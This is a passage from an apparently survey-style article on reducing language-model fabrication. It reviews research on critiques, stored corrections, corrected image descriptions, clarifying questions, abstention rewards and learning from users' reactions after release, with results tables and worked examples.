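| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
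| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

On two of the three puzzles, showing critiques to the student during ordinary training barely changed the accuracy of its first attempts, while both new methods more than doubled it. In maths, the improvements over ordinary GRPO were only 2 to 4 percentage points. Song and colleagues attribute the larger gains on the puzzles to the close resemblance between their test and training questions.

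They also replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then worked less well, so the student was learning from the content of the critiques, not just from a second try.

None of the tests measured fabrication. A student can work out the answer to a logic puzzle from the question, and a critique can show it where its reasoning went wrong. If the question asks for a birthday the student doesn't know, the critique would have to supply the date. The student would repeat that date in its second attempt, and self-distillation would train it to state the date from memory, much like fine-tuning on an unfamiliar fact.

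A model can't supply the date by criticising its own answers either. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of written feedback, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note that self-criticism can't provide the missing information when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge. Even on puzzles and maths, the student models that Song and colleagues trained to predict critiques stopped improving after a few rounds of self-criticism.

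### Keeping corrections in a memory

Developers can also store corrections outside the model without changing its weights. TeachMe, built by Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, answers science questions and lists the statements that support each answer. A user can reject a false statement or add a missing one, and the system saves the correction as a sentence. For later questions, TeachMe searches the saved sentences for matching words, adds up to five of them to the model's input and tries to build an explanation from each.

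In the penny example, the system first said that a penny is made of magnetic metal. When the user replied that it is made of copper, the system claimed that magnets attract copper, and the user rejected that too. The system could then use the saved correction to answer a question about a copper pan.

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues tested how well such corrections carry over to related questions. They chose 31 questions, based on five scientific facts, that were difficult for the system. Eight of their colleagues each corrected its answers to five of the questions, one for each fact, in an average of 19 minutes. The system's accuracy on those five questions was then 97%. On the other 26, which the colleagues had not seen, its accuracy rose from 38% to 55%.

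In a larger test with simulated users, the system received a relevant fact for every training question it got wrong. Accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0%. The researchers examined 50 of the remaining errors. In 27, the necessary fact was in the memory but the search failed to retrieve it. In 12, the fact was missing. In the other 11, the system retrieved the fact but either built a poor explanation or chose a different answer.

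These experiments measured transfer only between questions that share facts or topics. The researchers reshuffled the questions in one dataset because its creators had split it so that the training and test questions covered different topics. It is unknown how much a correction about magnets, for example, would help with a question about geology.

The questions were multiple choice and the system always answered, so it improved by getting more answers right rather than by abstaining more. The system's additional knowledge was in the memory, and the model would make the same mistakes without it. Storing corrections this way lets a developer inspect or delete them, and adding one does not disturb the model's other knowledge.

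However, an irrelevant correction can spoil an answer. When asked which of several options uses gills to breathe water, the system first correctly chose salmon. After a user taught it that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns, it retrieved that sentence and chose penguins. In the test with real users, 41 of 208 answers changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. Tayal and colleagues warn that false or outdated entries in a memory can also spread errors to later answers. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues used memories of at most about 2,000 facts. They expect that larger ones, especially with contributions from many users, would be harder to search and might contain contradictions.

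### Corrected descriptions of images

The most direct evidence that correcting errors reduces fabrication comes from models that describe images. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people compare a model's descriptions with the pictures and rewrite only the false parts. The corrections covered 1,400 prompts. The corrected descriptions averaged 64 words and contained two or three rewritten passages each. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

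Each original description and its corrected version formed a pair for DPO, with the corrected one preferred. The two differ only where the original was false, so the model can't learn to favor a length or style instead of accuracy. A ranking of two separately written descriptions wouldn't provide the right time on a clock if both had it wrong.

Yu and colleagues also gave the rewritten passages five times the weight of the rest. In place of the usual log-probability of a whole description, they used

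[Σ ln P(unchanged tokens) + 5 × Σ ln P(rewritten tokens)] ÷ (unchanged tokens + 5 × rewritten tokens)

where "tokens" in the second bracket means the number of tokens. Dividing by this weighted length stops long descriptions from having an advantage or disadvantage.

The model, Muffin, contains a language model with 13 billion weights. Before training it on the corrections, the researchers fine-tuned it on VQAv2, a collection of questions about pictures with human-written answers. People then marked the false statements in 146 responses from each version. The table shows the percentage of responses with at least one false statement.

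| False statements about | Original model | After VQAv2 only | After VQAv2 and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 33.6 | 34.3 | 21.9 |
| Positions | 16.4 | 17.1 | 7.5 |
| Numbers | 26.0 | 17.1 | 14.4 |
| Anything | 74.7 | 65.1 | 55.5 |

Responses with false statements about objects fell by about a third, from 49 to 32, entirely because of the corrections. The corrections account for only half of the overall improvement, because fine-tuning on VQAv2 had already removed many errors about numbers. The extra weight on rewritten passages made little difference. Without it, 57.5% of the 146 responses contained a false statement, only three more responses than with it.

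The model's informativeness score rose, so it does not seem to have become more accurate by giving less information. Its conversation score also rose, but its scores for detailed description and reasoning fell by 4 and 6 points. Trained on only 200 corrections, the model hallucinated about as often as one trained on more than ten times as many human rankings.

Models that describe images tend to report objects that usually appear in a scene, such as a person in any picture of a street. Yu and colleagues suggest that the corrections reduced this general tendency. In their tests, models invented common objects more often in pictures of typical scenes than in pictures overall. The difference was 1.7 percentage points for the corrected model and 5 to 9 points for four others, including GPT-4V. The comparison leaves out the original Muffin, so it can't show how much of the corrected model's advantage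 is due to the corrections.

Yu and colleagues left text-only models to future work, and the same method may not work as well for those models. Both the annotator and the model have the image, so the model can learn to check its statements against it. A text-only model asked for a stranger's birthday has nothing to check its answer against. The closest text-only tasks are summarising a document and answering from retrieved passages, so the results should transfer best to those.

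### Teachers who invent faults

Even skilled people often miss errors. For the OpenAI study *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review programs containing known bugs. The contractors spent about 50 minutes on each program but caught far fewer bugs than ChatGPT did. The researchers mainly blame the short reviews, and to a lesser extent gaps in the contractors' knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs.

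They then trained a specialised critic, CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, recorded the changes, and rated critiques of the altered programs. Because they knew where the bug was, they could more easily tell a good critique from a merely plausible one. The researchers used the ratings to train the critic with RLHF. On programs containing ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred the model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

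CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, another contractor read the critique and checked the answer. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, contractors rated supposedly flawless answers that low only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

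Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT reported bugs that did not exist, and did so much more often than people, although CriticGPT did it less than ChatGPT. A critic that makes more claims catches more real bugs and also invents more. To control this, McAleese and colleagues had the critic write 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

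A larger bonus favours longer critiques that catch more bugs but contain more false alarms. The researchers don't know which balance would produce the best training data.

Contractors also edited the critic's drafts, often by deleting comments. Together, the contractors and the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone. They invented fewer bugs than the critic did, but more than contractors working without it. Overall, invented bugs and trivial complaints remained common. The study didn't train a student model on the improved feedback, so it doesn't show whether the student would have learned more.

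In *Be My Tutor*, Byeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) found a cruder failure in feedback between two small language models. Both were versions of Qwen3-8B, each stronger in a different science. One reviewed the other's answer to a question about the frequency of a damped oscillator, a vibrating system that gradually loses energy. Given a general instruction to provide constructive feedback, it wrote about the density and ionisation potential of materials, which were irrelevant to the question.

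To prevent this, Byeon and colleagues require the tutor to begin by copying a technical term from the question. A program discards the feedback if the tutor gives no term, or gives one that is too general or not in the question. The program kept about 73% of the feedback at the start of training and 75% at the end. Only about 2.5% failed because the term didn't appear in the question. The check can catch feedback on the wrong topic, but a tutor could pass it by copying "damped frequency" and then explaining it wrongly.

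### When the student accepts a bad correction

A model may follow a wrong correction even if its first answer was right. Byeon and colleagues measured how often this happened by taking questions that a student model had answered correctly, showing it the tutor's feedback and having it answer again. In one chemistry example, the student had correctly ruled out an option because of a molecule's polar groups. The tutor put too much emphasis on the molecule's large ring structure, and the student switched to a wrong answer.

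Before each round of training, the researchers tested both models in both subjects. For each subject, they calculated how far each model fell short of the better score, as a fraction of that score, then added each model's two fractions. Only models with a total of 0.2 or less could act as tutors. For example, if one model scored 100 in physics and 70 in chemistry, and the other scored 70 and 100, each would have a total of 0.3, so neither could tutor the other.

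Tutors that failed this test turned right answers into wrong ones 2.4 times as often as tutors that passed. The table shows the percentage of right answers that became wrong, grouped by how many of the student's eight attempts were wrong before feedback.

| Wrong attempts out of eight | Tutor passed | Tutor failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| 0–4 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| 5–7 | 5.4 | 13.7 |
| 7 | 13.8 | 21.9 |

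Students were most easily misled on questions they seldom got right. On these, even a qualified tutor led them to abandon about one right answer in seven. Weaker tutors restricted to their better subject still led students to abandon right answers 1.4 times as often as qualified tutors did in that subject.

With both safeguards, the students' average scores after training were 1.3 to 5.7 percentage points higher than those of students that learned only from their own right answers. Feedback from an imperfect teacher can therefore help overall if something limits the damage from bad advice.

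The training methods differ in how well they handle wrong critiques. Scheurer and colleagues choose the revision that best incorporates the critique, so if the critique is wrong, the procedure may favour the revision that best reproduces the error. Song and colleagues score the revised answer separately, which discourages answers that a bad critique has made worse. But reliable scoring requires an answer key or some other way to check the answer, and the teacher has neither for many of the obscure facts that models fabricate.

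## Teaching a model to ask questions

The teachers in the previous section corrected answers the model had already given. A model can also ask a question before it answers, and whether that helps depends on what information is missing.

A model can ask the user for missing information when a request is ambiguous, or when it is clear but leaves out a fact the user knows. The United States has many towns called Springfield, so a model asked when Springfield was founded could give the date for the wrong one. A model asked how much of a medicine a child can take may need the child's weight, and if it doesn't ask, it has to assume one. Asking doesn't help when the user doesn't know the answer either, as with the birthday of an obscure village doctor. The model should then look the date up or abstain.

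Asking questions can keep a model from inventing what the user meant or what the user's circumstances are, but it can do little about obscure facts, where fabrication is most common.

### Early experiments with a simulated teacher

In *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) trained programs, much simpler than today's language models, to answer questions about films. The student program had a list of facts, such as who starred in *Forrest Gump*, and in most experiments a simulator played the teacher. The researchers made the task harder by misspelling words in the teacher's questions or by hiding facts from the student.

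When the student could ask what a misspelled question meant, its accuracy rose from 75% to 89%. When the researchers hid the answer, a student that couldn't ask got less than 1% of the questions right. One that could ask got the answer from the teacher, went through some unrelated questions, and then answered the original question correctly 88.5% of the time. With human teachers, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, accuracy on a similar task rose from 31% to 80%. These teachers already knew the answers, unlike most people who ask a chatbot a question.

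A student could also come to depend on asking. A student that had asked about every misspelled question in training got 64% right when it had to answer without help, compared with 75% for a student that had never asked.

### Finding out what the user wants

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken et al., 2024) trained a language model, Mistral 7B, to ask about users' preferences. A second model played a user with an invented biography, such as a bistro owner from Kansas, and made an everyday request, such as asking for help preparing for a job interview. Mistral received only the request, while GPT-4 also received the biography and wrote an ideal reply.

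For each pairing of a request and a biography, Mistral held ten conversations of up to three turns. The researchers kept the one that maximised

ln P(ideal reply | request and conversation)

where P is the probability according to the original Mistral. By this measure, a question is good if the user's answer makes the ideal reply easier to predict. They fine-tuned Mistral on its questions from the chosen conversations and on its own replies to the requests, then repeated the process.

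After two rounds of training, the model wrote replies that GPT-4 preferred to the original model's on 72% of tasks. When the original model wrote its replies from the trained model's conversations, it won only 57% of the comparisons, so much of the improvement came from learning to use the answers, not only from asking better questions.

Training on the questions alone produced a model that kept asking questions and could no longer answer. Training on GPT-4's ideal replies also failed. The model's win rate fell and then returned to 50%, which Andukuri and colleagues attribute to hallucination. GPT-4 had access to the users' biographies, so its replies contained details the users had never mentioned, and a model trained to imitate those replies learned to make up facts about its users. Schulman described the same problem with facts about the world.

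### Rewarding the whole conversation

Andukuri and colleagues also cite research linking RLHF to fewer follow-up questions. A likely reason is that RLHF usually scores one reply at a time, and a question hasn't solved anything yet. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore score a reply by what happens after it. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reply's reward is the average score of several such continuations:

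score = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The first term, task success, compares the final result with a reference solution. The second subtracts points for the amount of text in the conversation, at a rate set by λ, up to 1 point. The third is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was.

In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gave a complete function that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user had not asked for. The other reply asked which tool and options the user wanted. A language model that judged only the replies themselves found the complete function more helpful, although it was wrong. An evaluation that looked two or three turns ahead strongly favoured the question, because asking it led to a function that passed every test.

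The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way. On hard maths problems discussed with a simulated user, its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 16.5%, and the average conversation shrank from 3,400 tokens to 2,370. The original model reached 12.5% accuracy when prompted to ask questions.

They then had 201 people write a document with one of the three versions. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and its users finished 10.4% sooner than users of the original model. Users of the version that had only been told to ask questions took the longest, and one complained that it kept repeating the same ones. The participants judged their documents and the experience of writing them, so the study doesn't show whether the documents contained fewer false statements.

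A model has to anticipate how the user will respond to ask a useful question, and skill at solving problems doesn't seem to give it this ability. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had models answer a question and then write the user's next message. Among eight Qwen3.5 models, accuracy on school maths problems rose from about 41% for the smallest to 96.8% for the largest. But when the models always chose the most likely next token, five of the eight never wrote a user message that responded to the answer. With more random sampling, one model did so 22% of the time, so the ability was partly there. The test measures a skill related to asking questions, but it doesn't test question-asking directly.

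### Social meta-learning

Psychologists use the term *social meta-learning* for the way children learn how to learn from other people. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues), a Google DeepMind study published in February 2026, turned the idea into a training method. It aims to make the student better at obtaining and using critiques, whereas Song and colleagues, whose work is described in the previous section, trained a student to do without them.

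A student model has up to four turns to solve a maths problem. After each failed attempt, a teacher model that has the correct answer offers guidance. In the main experiments both were versions of Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small Google model, and only the student was trained. The whole conversation earns a reward only if the final answer is correct. The student holds eight conversations about each problem, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares them, makes the successful ones more likely. Many of the 2,000 olympiad-level training problems were too hard for the student to solve in one turn, so it often had to get useful information from the teacher to earn a reward.

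With reinforcement learning alone, the student was slow to learn to ask questions, so the researchers added a first stage called *Q-priming*. When the student made a wrong attempt in a practice conversation, a program sometimes replaced the attempt with a question. To make the question useful, the student wrote it while looking at the solution and its earlier attempt. The chance of a replacement fell by a quarter with each turn, so most questions came early. The researchers fine-tuned the student on these conversations before starting reinforcement learning.

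They tested the method on easier maths problems, given either whole or in pieces over several turns. All the training problems had been complete from the start. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Training | Whole problem | Piece by piece |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 62.7 |
| Fine-tuning on solutions | 92.5 | 63.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, single turn | 94.4 | 63.7 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | 93.2 | 67.1 |
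| Reinforcement learning on conversations | 94.1 | 69.9 |

Single-turn reinforcement learning improved results on problems given all at once but barely helped when the information came in pieces. Reinforcement learning on conversations raised accuracy on problems given in pieces by 7 percentage points. The model still scored 24 points lower on these than on problems given all at once, compared with 29 points lower before training.

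The simulated user in this test supplied the next piece on every turn, whether or not the model asked. The higher score therefore shows that the model got better at waiting for information or combining it, but not that its questions obtained any. A separate analysis examined how Q-priming changed behaviour on the same kind of incomplete problem. The Q-primed model was more than five times as likely as the original to ask a clarifying question, and it made far fewer premature attempts to answer. A premature attempt must rely on an invented assumption about the missing pieces, so making fewer of them reduces one kind of fabrication.

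What the student learned also carried over to other tasks. After training on maths, it made better use of feedback on programming problems. The teacher there had only the results of test runs, not a solution, so the student must have learned more than how to get an answer from a teacher who has it. Training on programming also helped with maths. Although training conversations lasted at most four turns, the student continued to improve over ten turns in testing. A stronger teacher made little difference during training, but during testing it gave more useful feedback and led to better results.

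Both participants were models, every task was in maths or programming, and Cook and colleagues didn't measure factual hallucination. During training, the teacher always had information that could help, so the student never practised recognising that the other party doesn't know either, which is the usual situation when someone asks a chatbot for a fact.

### Saying what is missing

If a model refuses a question, the user may not know what to do next. In *Abstain-R1* (April 2026), Liang, Zhai and Kang reward a model for also saying what prevents it from answering. They exclude ambiguously worded questions and concentrate on clear questions whose answers can't be worked out. One example defines a number x and asks for x² + y without defining y. If the model says that y is missing, the user can supply it, so the refusal works like a question.

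Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards are:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" | "I don't know", with the right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Unanswerable question | none | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

A small language model checks whether the explanation matches a reference. Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on about 4,600 examples generated by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3. They then trained it with GRPO on the training data from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, with about 30% of the problems unanswerable. The results below are percentages of the answerable or unanswerable test questions.

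| | Answerable: right | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: also explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Full method | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Without the reward for explanations | 55.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| Without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

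The model trained with the full method correctly explained what was wrong with more than half of the unanswerable questions, compared with 46.5% for DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. The reward for explanations added only about 5 points, and the model learned much of the skill from DeepSeek-V3's examples.

Liang and colleagues say that the method preserves performance on answerable questions, and it does compared with the original model. But the same training without unanswerable questions produced a model that scored 10 points higher on answerable questions and almost never refused one, so learning to abstain meant fewer right answers.

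The rewards also limit what the model can learn about gaps in its own knowledge. On an answerable question, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" loses a point, so a model that has forgotten the answer scores higher by guessing. If it has no chance of answering correctly, abstaining scores higher only when the question is more than 50% likely to be unanswerable, or more than 77% likely if the model can't explain why it is unanswerable. The method teaches a model to notice what is missing from a question, but it could also make the model more likely to fabricate facts that it should know but doesn't.

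### A threshold for asking

A developer can also calculate when a model should ask, without changing the model. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) did this for robots controlled by a language model. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot should ask which one to use, because the metal bowl could start a fire.

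The language model first lists four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each option. These probabilities may be badly calibrated, so the researchers use a method called *conformal prediction* to decide which options to take seriously. They collect N example scenarios, label the correct option in each, and calculate

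score = 1 − probability the model gave to the correct option

They also choose an acceptable failure rate, ε. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. If that score is q, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q. It acts if only one option remains and otherwise asks a person to choose.

Suppose there are 99 examples and the acceptable failure rate is 10%. The relevant score is then the 90th. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 20%. If it gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 30%, it keeps both and asks which one to use. If it gives them 85% and 10%, it keeps only the plastic bowl and uses it.

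This rule keeps the correct option at least 90% of the time. If a new scenario comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the correct option passes the threshold. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a less suitable model asks for help more often. In a kitchen experiment, the robot needed help with 67% of tasks when it used Google's PaLM 2 and would have needed help with 86% using GPT-3.5.

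Strictly, the 90% is an average over possible sets of examples. Ren and colleagues wanted to use one set for all later tasks, so they collected 400 examples and made the threshold slightly stricter. The guarantee then holds for 99% of the sets they might have drawn.

Getting from keeping the correct option to completing the task assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene fully, the person answers correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen action. In the kitchen, where the target was 85%, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. A robot that never asked questions chose a correct plan in 62% of trials.

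The assumption about the person doesn't hold for facts that nobody in the conversation knows. If the remaining options are several possible birthdays, for example, the user can't choose between them. A chatbot could abstain whenever more than one option remains, but the guarantee wouldn't cover the accuracy of the answers it does give. If the failure rate were 10% and half of all questions had a single remaining option, all the failures could fall in that half, and only 80% of the chatbot's answers would be right.

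### The cost of needless questions

Few people would want to use a model that asked about everything, even though it would rarely act on a wrong assumption. Li and colleagues gave the student 1 point for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and subtracted a penalty for each question, which they varied from 0 to 2 points. If asking raises the chance of being right from p to p′, it gains 2 × (p′ − p) points on average, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty is smaller than that gain. For example, a question that raises the chance from 50% to 90% is worthwhile if the penalty is below 0.8 points. The trained students behaved much as this predicts. They asked less as the penalty rose, and students with all the relevant facts stopped asking at a lower penalty than students with missing facts did.

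Wu and colleagues penalize the length of the conversation instead, so a short question can raise the model's reward if it avoids a long, useless draft. But their reward also includes up to one point for interactivity, which may encourage unnecessary questions. They trained a model on programming conversations, then tested it on questions of another kind, some ambiguous and some clear. It asked for clarification of 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. However, it also asked for needless clarification of 28% of the clear questions, up from 10%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this training reduces mistakes overall only when more than about a third of all questions are ambiguous.

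Cook and colleagues discount the reward by a factor of 0.7 per turn, so delaying a correct answer by one turn reduces its reward by 30%. Their piece-by-piece test has no such penalty. Every problem starts out incomplete, and the next piece arrives whatever the model does. The fivefold increase in clarifying questions therefore doesn't show whether the model would also ask them when a user's request is already complete.

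Liang and colleagues' scheme deducts a point when the model refuses an answerable question. This penalty reduced refusals of answerable questions from 36% to 20%, but it also reduced correct refusals of unanswerable questions from 82% to 68%.

Ren and colleagues let the user choose how often the robot may fail, and the robot asks for help as often as that requires, with no penalty for asking. Their method, which uses conformal prediction, needed help with 67% of the kitchen tasks. A simpler rule, which added up the model's probabilities until they passed a set total, needed help with 81% to reach the same rate of correct plans. Asking about two tasks in three would still be tiresome in an ordinary kitchen, although the test deliberately included ambiguous and potentially unsafe instructions. Users could reduce the number of questions by accepting more failures, but the method treats all failures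 alike, whether the robot picks up the wrong drink or puts a metal bowl in the microwave.

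## Learning from users after release

Paid raters and experts see only a small sample of a model's output, while users react to its replies constantly and for free. They correct mistakes, rephrase requests the model misunderstood, complain about the format, say thank you or give up. Developers can use these reactions to keep training a model long after its release, on the questions people really ask.

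*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system of this kind, the self-feeding chatbot. It estimated how satisfied the user was with its last reply. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the chatbot asked for feedback, and the user's answer became a new training example without anyone inspecting or cleaning it. The researchers expected that a released chatbot could eventually collect 100 times as many examples this way as its developers had started with, at very little cost. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot with 175 billion weights that Meta put on a public web page and planned to keep training on its conversations there.

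### Learning from the next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on ordinary conversations without ratings or a reward model. Their method relies on a model's ability to improve a reply once it has seen how the user reacted. The training program takes the original reply and calculates the probability of each token twice. The second time, it adds the user's next message to the prompt, with an instruction to use it as guidance. The training signal for a token is

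signal = ln [P(token | request, next message, earlier tokens) ÷ P(token | request, earlier tokens)]

Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely, and tokens with a negative signal less likely, when the model is given only the request. This is a form of self-distillation, but unlike Song and colleagues' version, it doesn't require the model to write a second attempt.

In one example, a user asked whether water is wet and wanted YES or NO as the answer. The model replied "YES, water is wet." and the user wrote back, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose, using invented figures, that the model first gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 60%, but gives it only 3% when the complaint is added to its context. The signal for the comma is ln(0.03 ÷ 0.60), or −3.0, so training strongly discourages it. If the probability of "YES" rises from 80% to 84%, its signal is only +0.05. The model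 therefore learns to stop after one word while learning almost nothing about whether water is wet.

The signal is usually close to zero if the user's next message is unrelated to the reply. When a user asked for an email to a teammate and then asked for 27 × 4, the second request had hardly any effect on the email's tokens.

The researchers trained four models on about 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat filtered for signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for revision. They also trained Qwen3-8B on the same number of conversations picked at random from WildChat. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores in per cent.

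| Test | Before training | After filtered conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General quality of replies (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and programming requests | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

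When the conversations contain feedback, the gains are small but appear on every test. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got slightly worse at hard maths and programming requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the replies in these conversations, so the researchers checked whether the model was just copying them. Copying can't explain the gains, because ordinary fine-tuning on the replies cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9%.

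### Keeping a lesson within its scope

A user who asks for a kitchen analogy may not want one in every later answer. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (August 2026), Li, Pan and colleagues therefore have the model split each message into separate points and decide how widely each one should apply. A point is a *Fix* if every fully valid answer to the original request would have to satisfy it, such as correcting a factual error or keeping to a length limit. It is a *Spec* if only some valid answers would satisfy it, as with the kitchen analogy. Vague remarks, contradictory instructions and new requests, such as asking for an unrelated poem, are *Null*, and the model learns nothing from them.

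The researchers then train two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an otherwise unchanged model. The first learns from the Fixes by self-distillation and changes the model's default behaviour. A drift penalty, like the one in RLHF, discourages other changes. The second learns from the Specs. Given a request and a draft answer, it either leaves the draft alone or outputs what to add or change. In tests, it led to changes in fewer than one answer in five.

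On MemoryBench, a test of learning from simulated feedback, this raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, compared with 49.6 for self-distillation on whole messages. Combining Fixes and Specs in one adapter lowered the score of a second model, Ministral3-14B, from 53.2 to 51.1. After training on real conversations, Ministral's instruction-following score rose by about 4 percentage points, and its MMLU-Pro score barely changed.

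Only about a fifth of the points real users made were Fixes, and nearly two fifths were Null. A language model used to assess the feedback rated it fully usable in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones. Experiments with simulated users may therefore make learning from reactions look easier than it is.

The sorting limits how widely a lesson applies, but it doesn't check whether the lesson is true. A factual correction is a Fix, so it goes into the adapter that affects every answer. The model being trained does the sorting without consulting an outside source. If a user corrects a date the model never learned, the model has no good way to tell whether the new date is right.

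### What approval says about accuracy

The experiments with real conversations give little sign that users' reactions make a model more truthful. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, and it scored 36.6% before training and 36.5% after. They didn't test whether the model fabricated less on obscure questions or abstained when it should have.

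They also trained models for simulated users with particular tastes. One user liked short, casual answers for beginners. After 50 interactions, another language model acting as judge preferred the trained model's answers more than 85% of the time, but it was told to consider only style and ignore factual correctness.

According to the method's theory, under idealised assumptions, the signal for a whole reply equals, on average, the user's own reward for that reply minus a correction term. One assumption is that the model treats the user's next message as evidence about what the reply was. Taken literally, this would fail in the water example, because a wordy reply is the most likely to provoke that complaint, so the complaint would make the wordy reply more probable. The method works there because the prompt presents the message as guidance. Even if the assumptions held, training would favour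 accurate answers only as far as users wanted and could recognise them.

Bayes' rule shows how much an approving reaction should change the odds that an answer is right:

odds after approval = odds before × P(approval if right) ÷ P(approval if wrong)

If users approve of 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by four, which raises an even chance to 80%. If users can't tell right answers from wrong ones, they approve of both equally often, and approval doesn't change the odds. For example, someone who asks for a village doctor's birthday will thank the model as warmly for a wrong date as for the right one. Interpreting users' reactions more carefully won't help, because those reactions can't contain information the users don't have.

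Users know many things that a model doesn't, such as what they meant, which style they like and whether a program crashed when they ran it. Their reactions can teach a model about these things, which it couldn't learn by itself.

On obscure facts, however, reactions could make fabrication worse. If users thank a model for any specific date and complain about "I don't know", training on their reactions rewards wrong answers as much as right ones and penalizes abstaining. Users not objecting may have a similar effect. When users changed the subject, Kleine Buening and colleagues occasionally found a weak positive signal, particularly on tokens the model had been uncertain about. An invented detail that the user doesn't notice is likely to contain such tokens.

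### Polite users and a model that stopped buying

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, followed models that learned from their own work every night. In most of the experiments, Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, shopped for a simulated user in WebShop, a simulated online shop. It attempted 30 requests a day. A judge decided which attempts had gone well, and overnight the model trained an adapter to imitate them. Kongsilp calls each run of this daily cycle a "life". He ran 127 lives, the longest lasting a year, and regularly tested the model on 50 requests kept out of training, scoring it from 0 to 100.

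The first experiment compared judges, with up to five lives for each.

| Who chose the lessons | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The shop's own score for the purchase | 63.2 |
| A fixed rule that never misread the user's verdict | 41.6 |
| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model itself, after seeing the user's words | 23.1 |
| No training | 14.2 |

On day 7, the models that judged their own work averaged 55 if they didn't see the user's words and 45 if they did. Both groups then declined. Over a year, five runs in which the model judged itself after seeing the user's words fell to an average of 5, while one run in which the model learned from the shop's own score ended at 61.

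Kongsilp then had a separate model, which the shopping model couldn't change, judge the user's reactions. This classifier saw the request, what the user did next and what the user said, but not what the shopping model had bought. It rated each reaction as approval or disapproval and left out unclear ones. The first version worked fairly well with users who reacted plainly, and four of its five lives scored 34 to 59 on day 14.

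For the next experiment, Kongsilp made the users more realistic. Some gave vague replies or moved on without comment, and some thanked the model after it had failed. He also trained a new classifier on a larger model's judgements. Two of the five lives that used it reached 55 and 57, close to the 62 reached with the shop's own score. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered.

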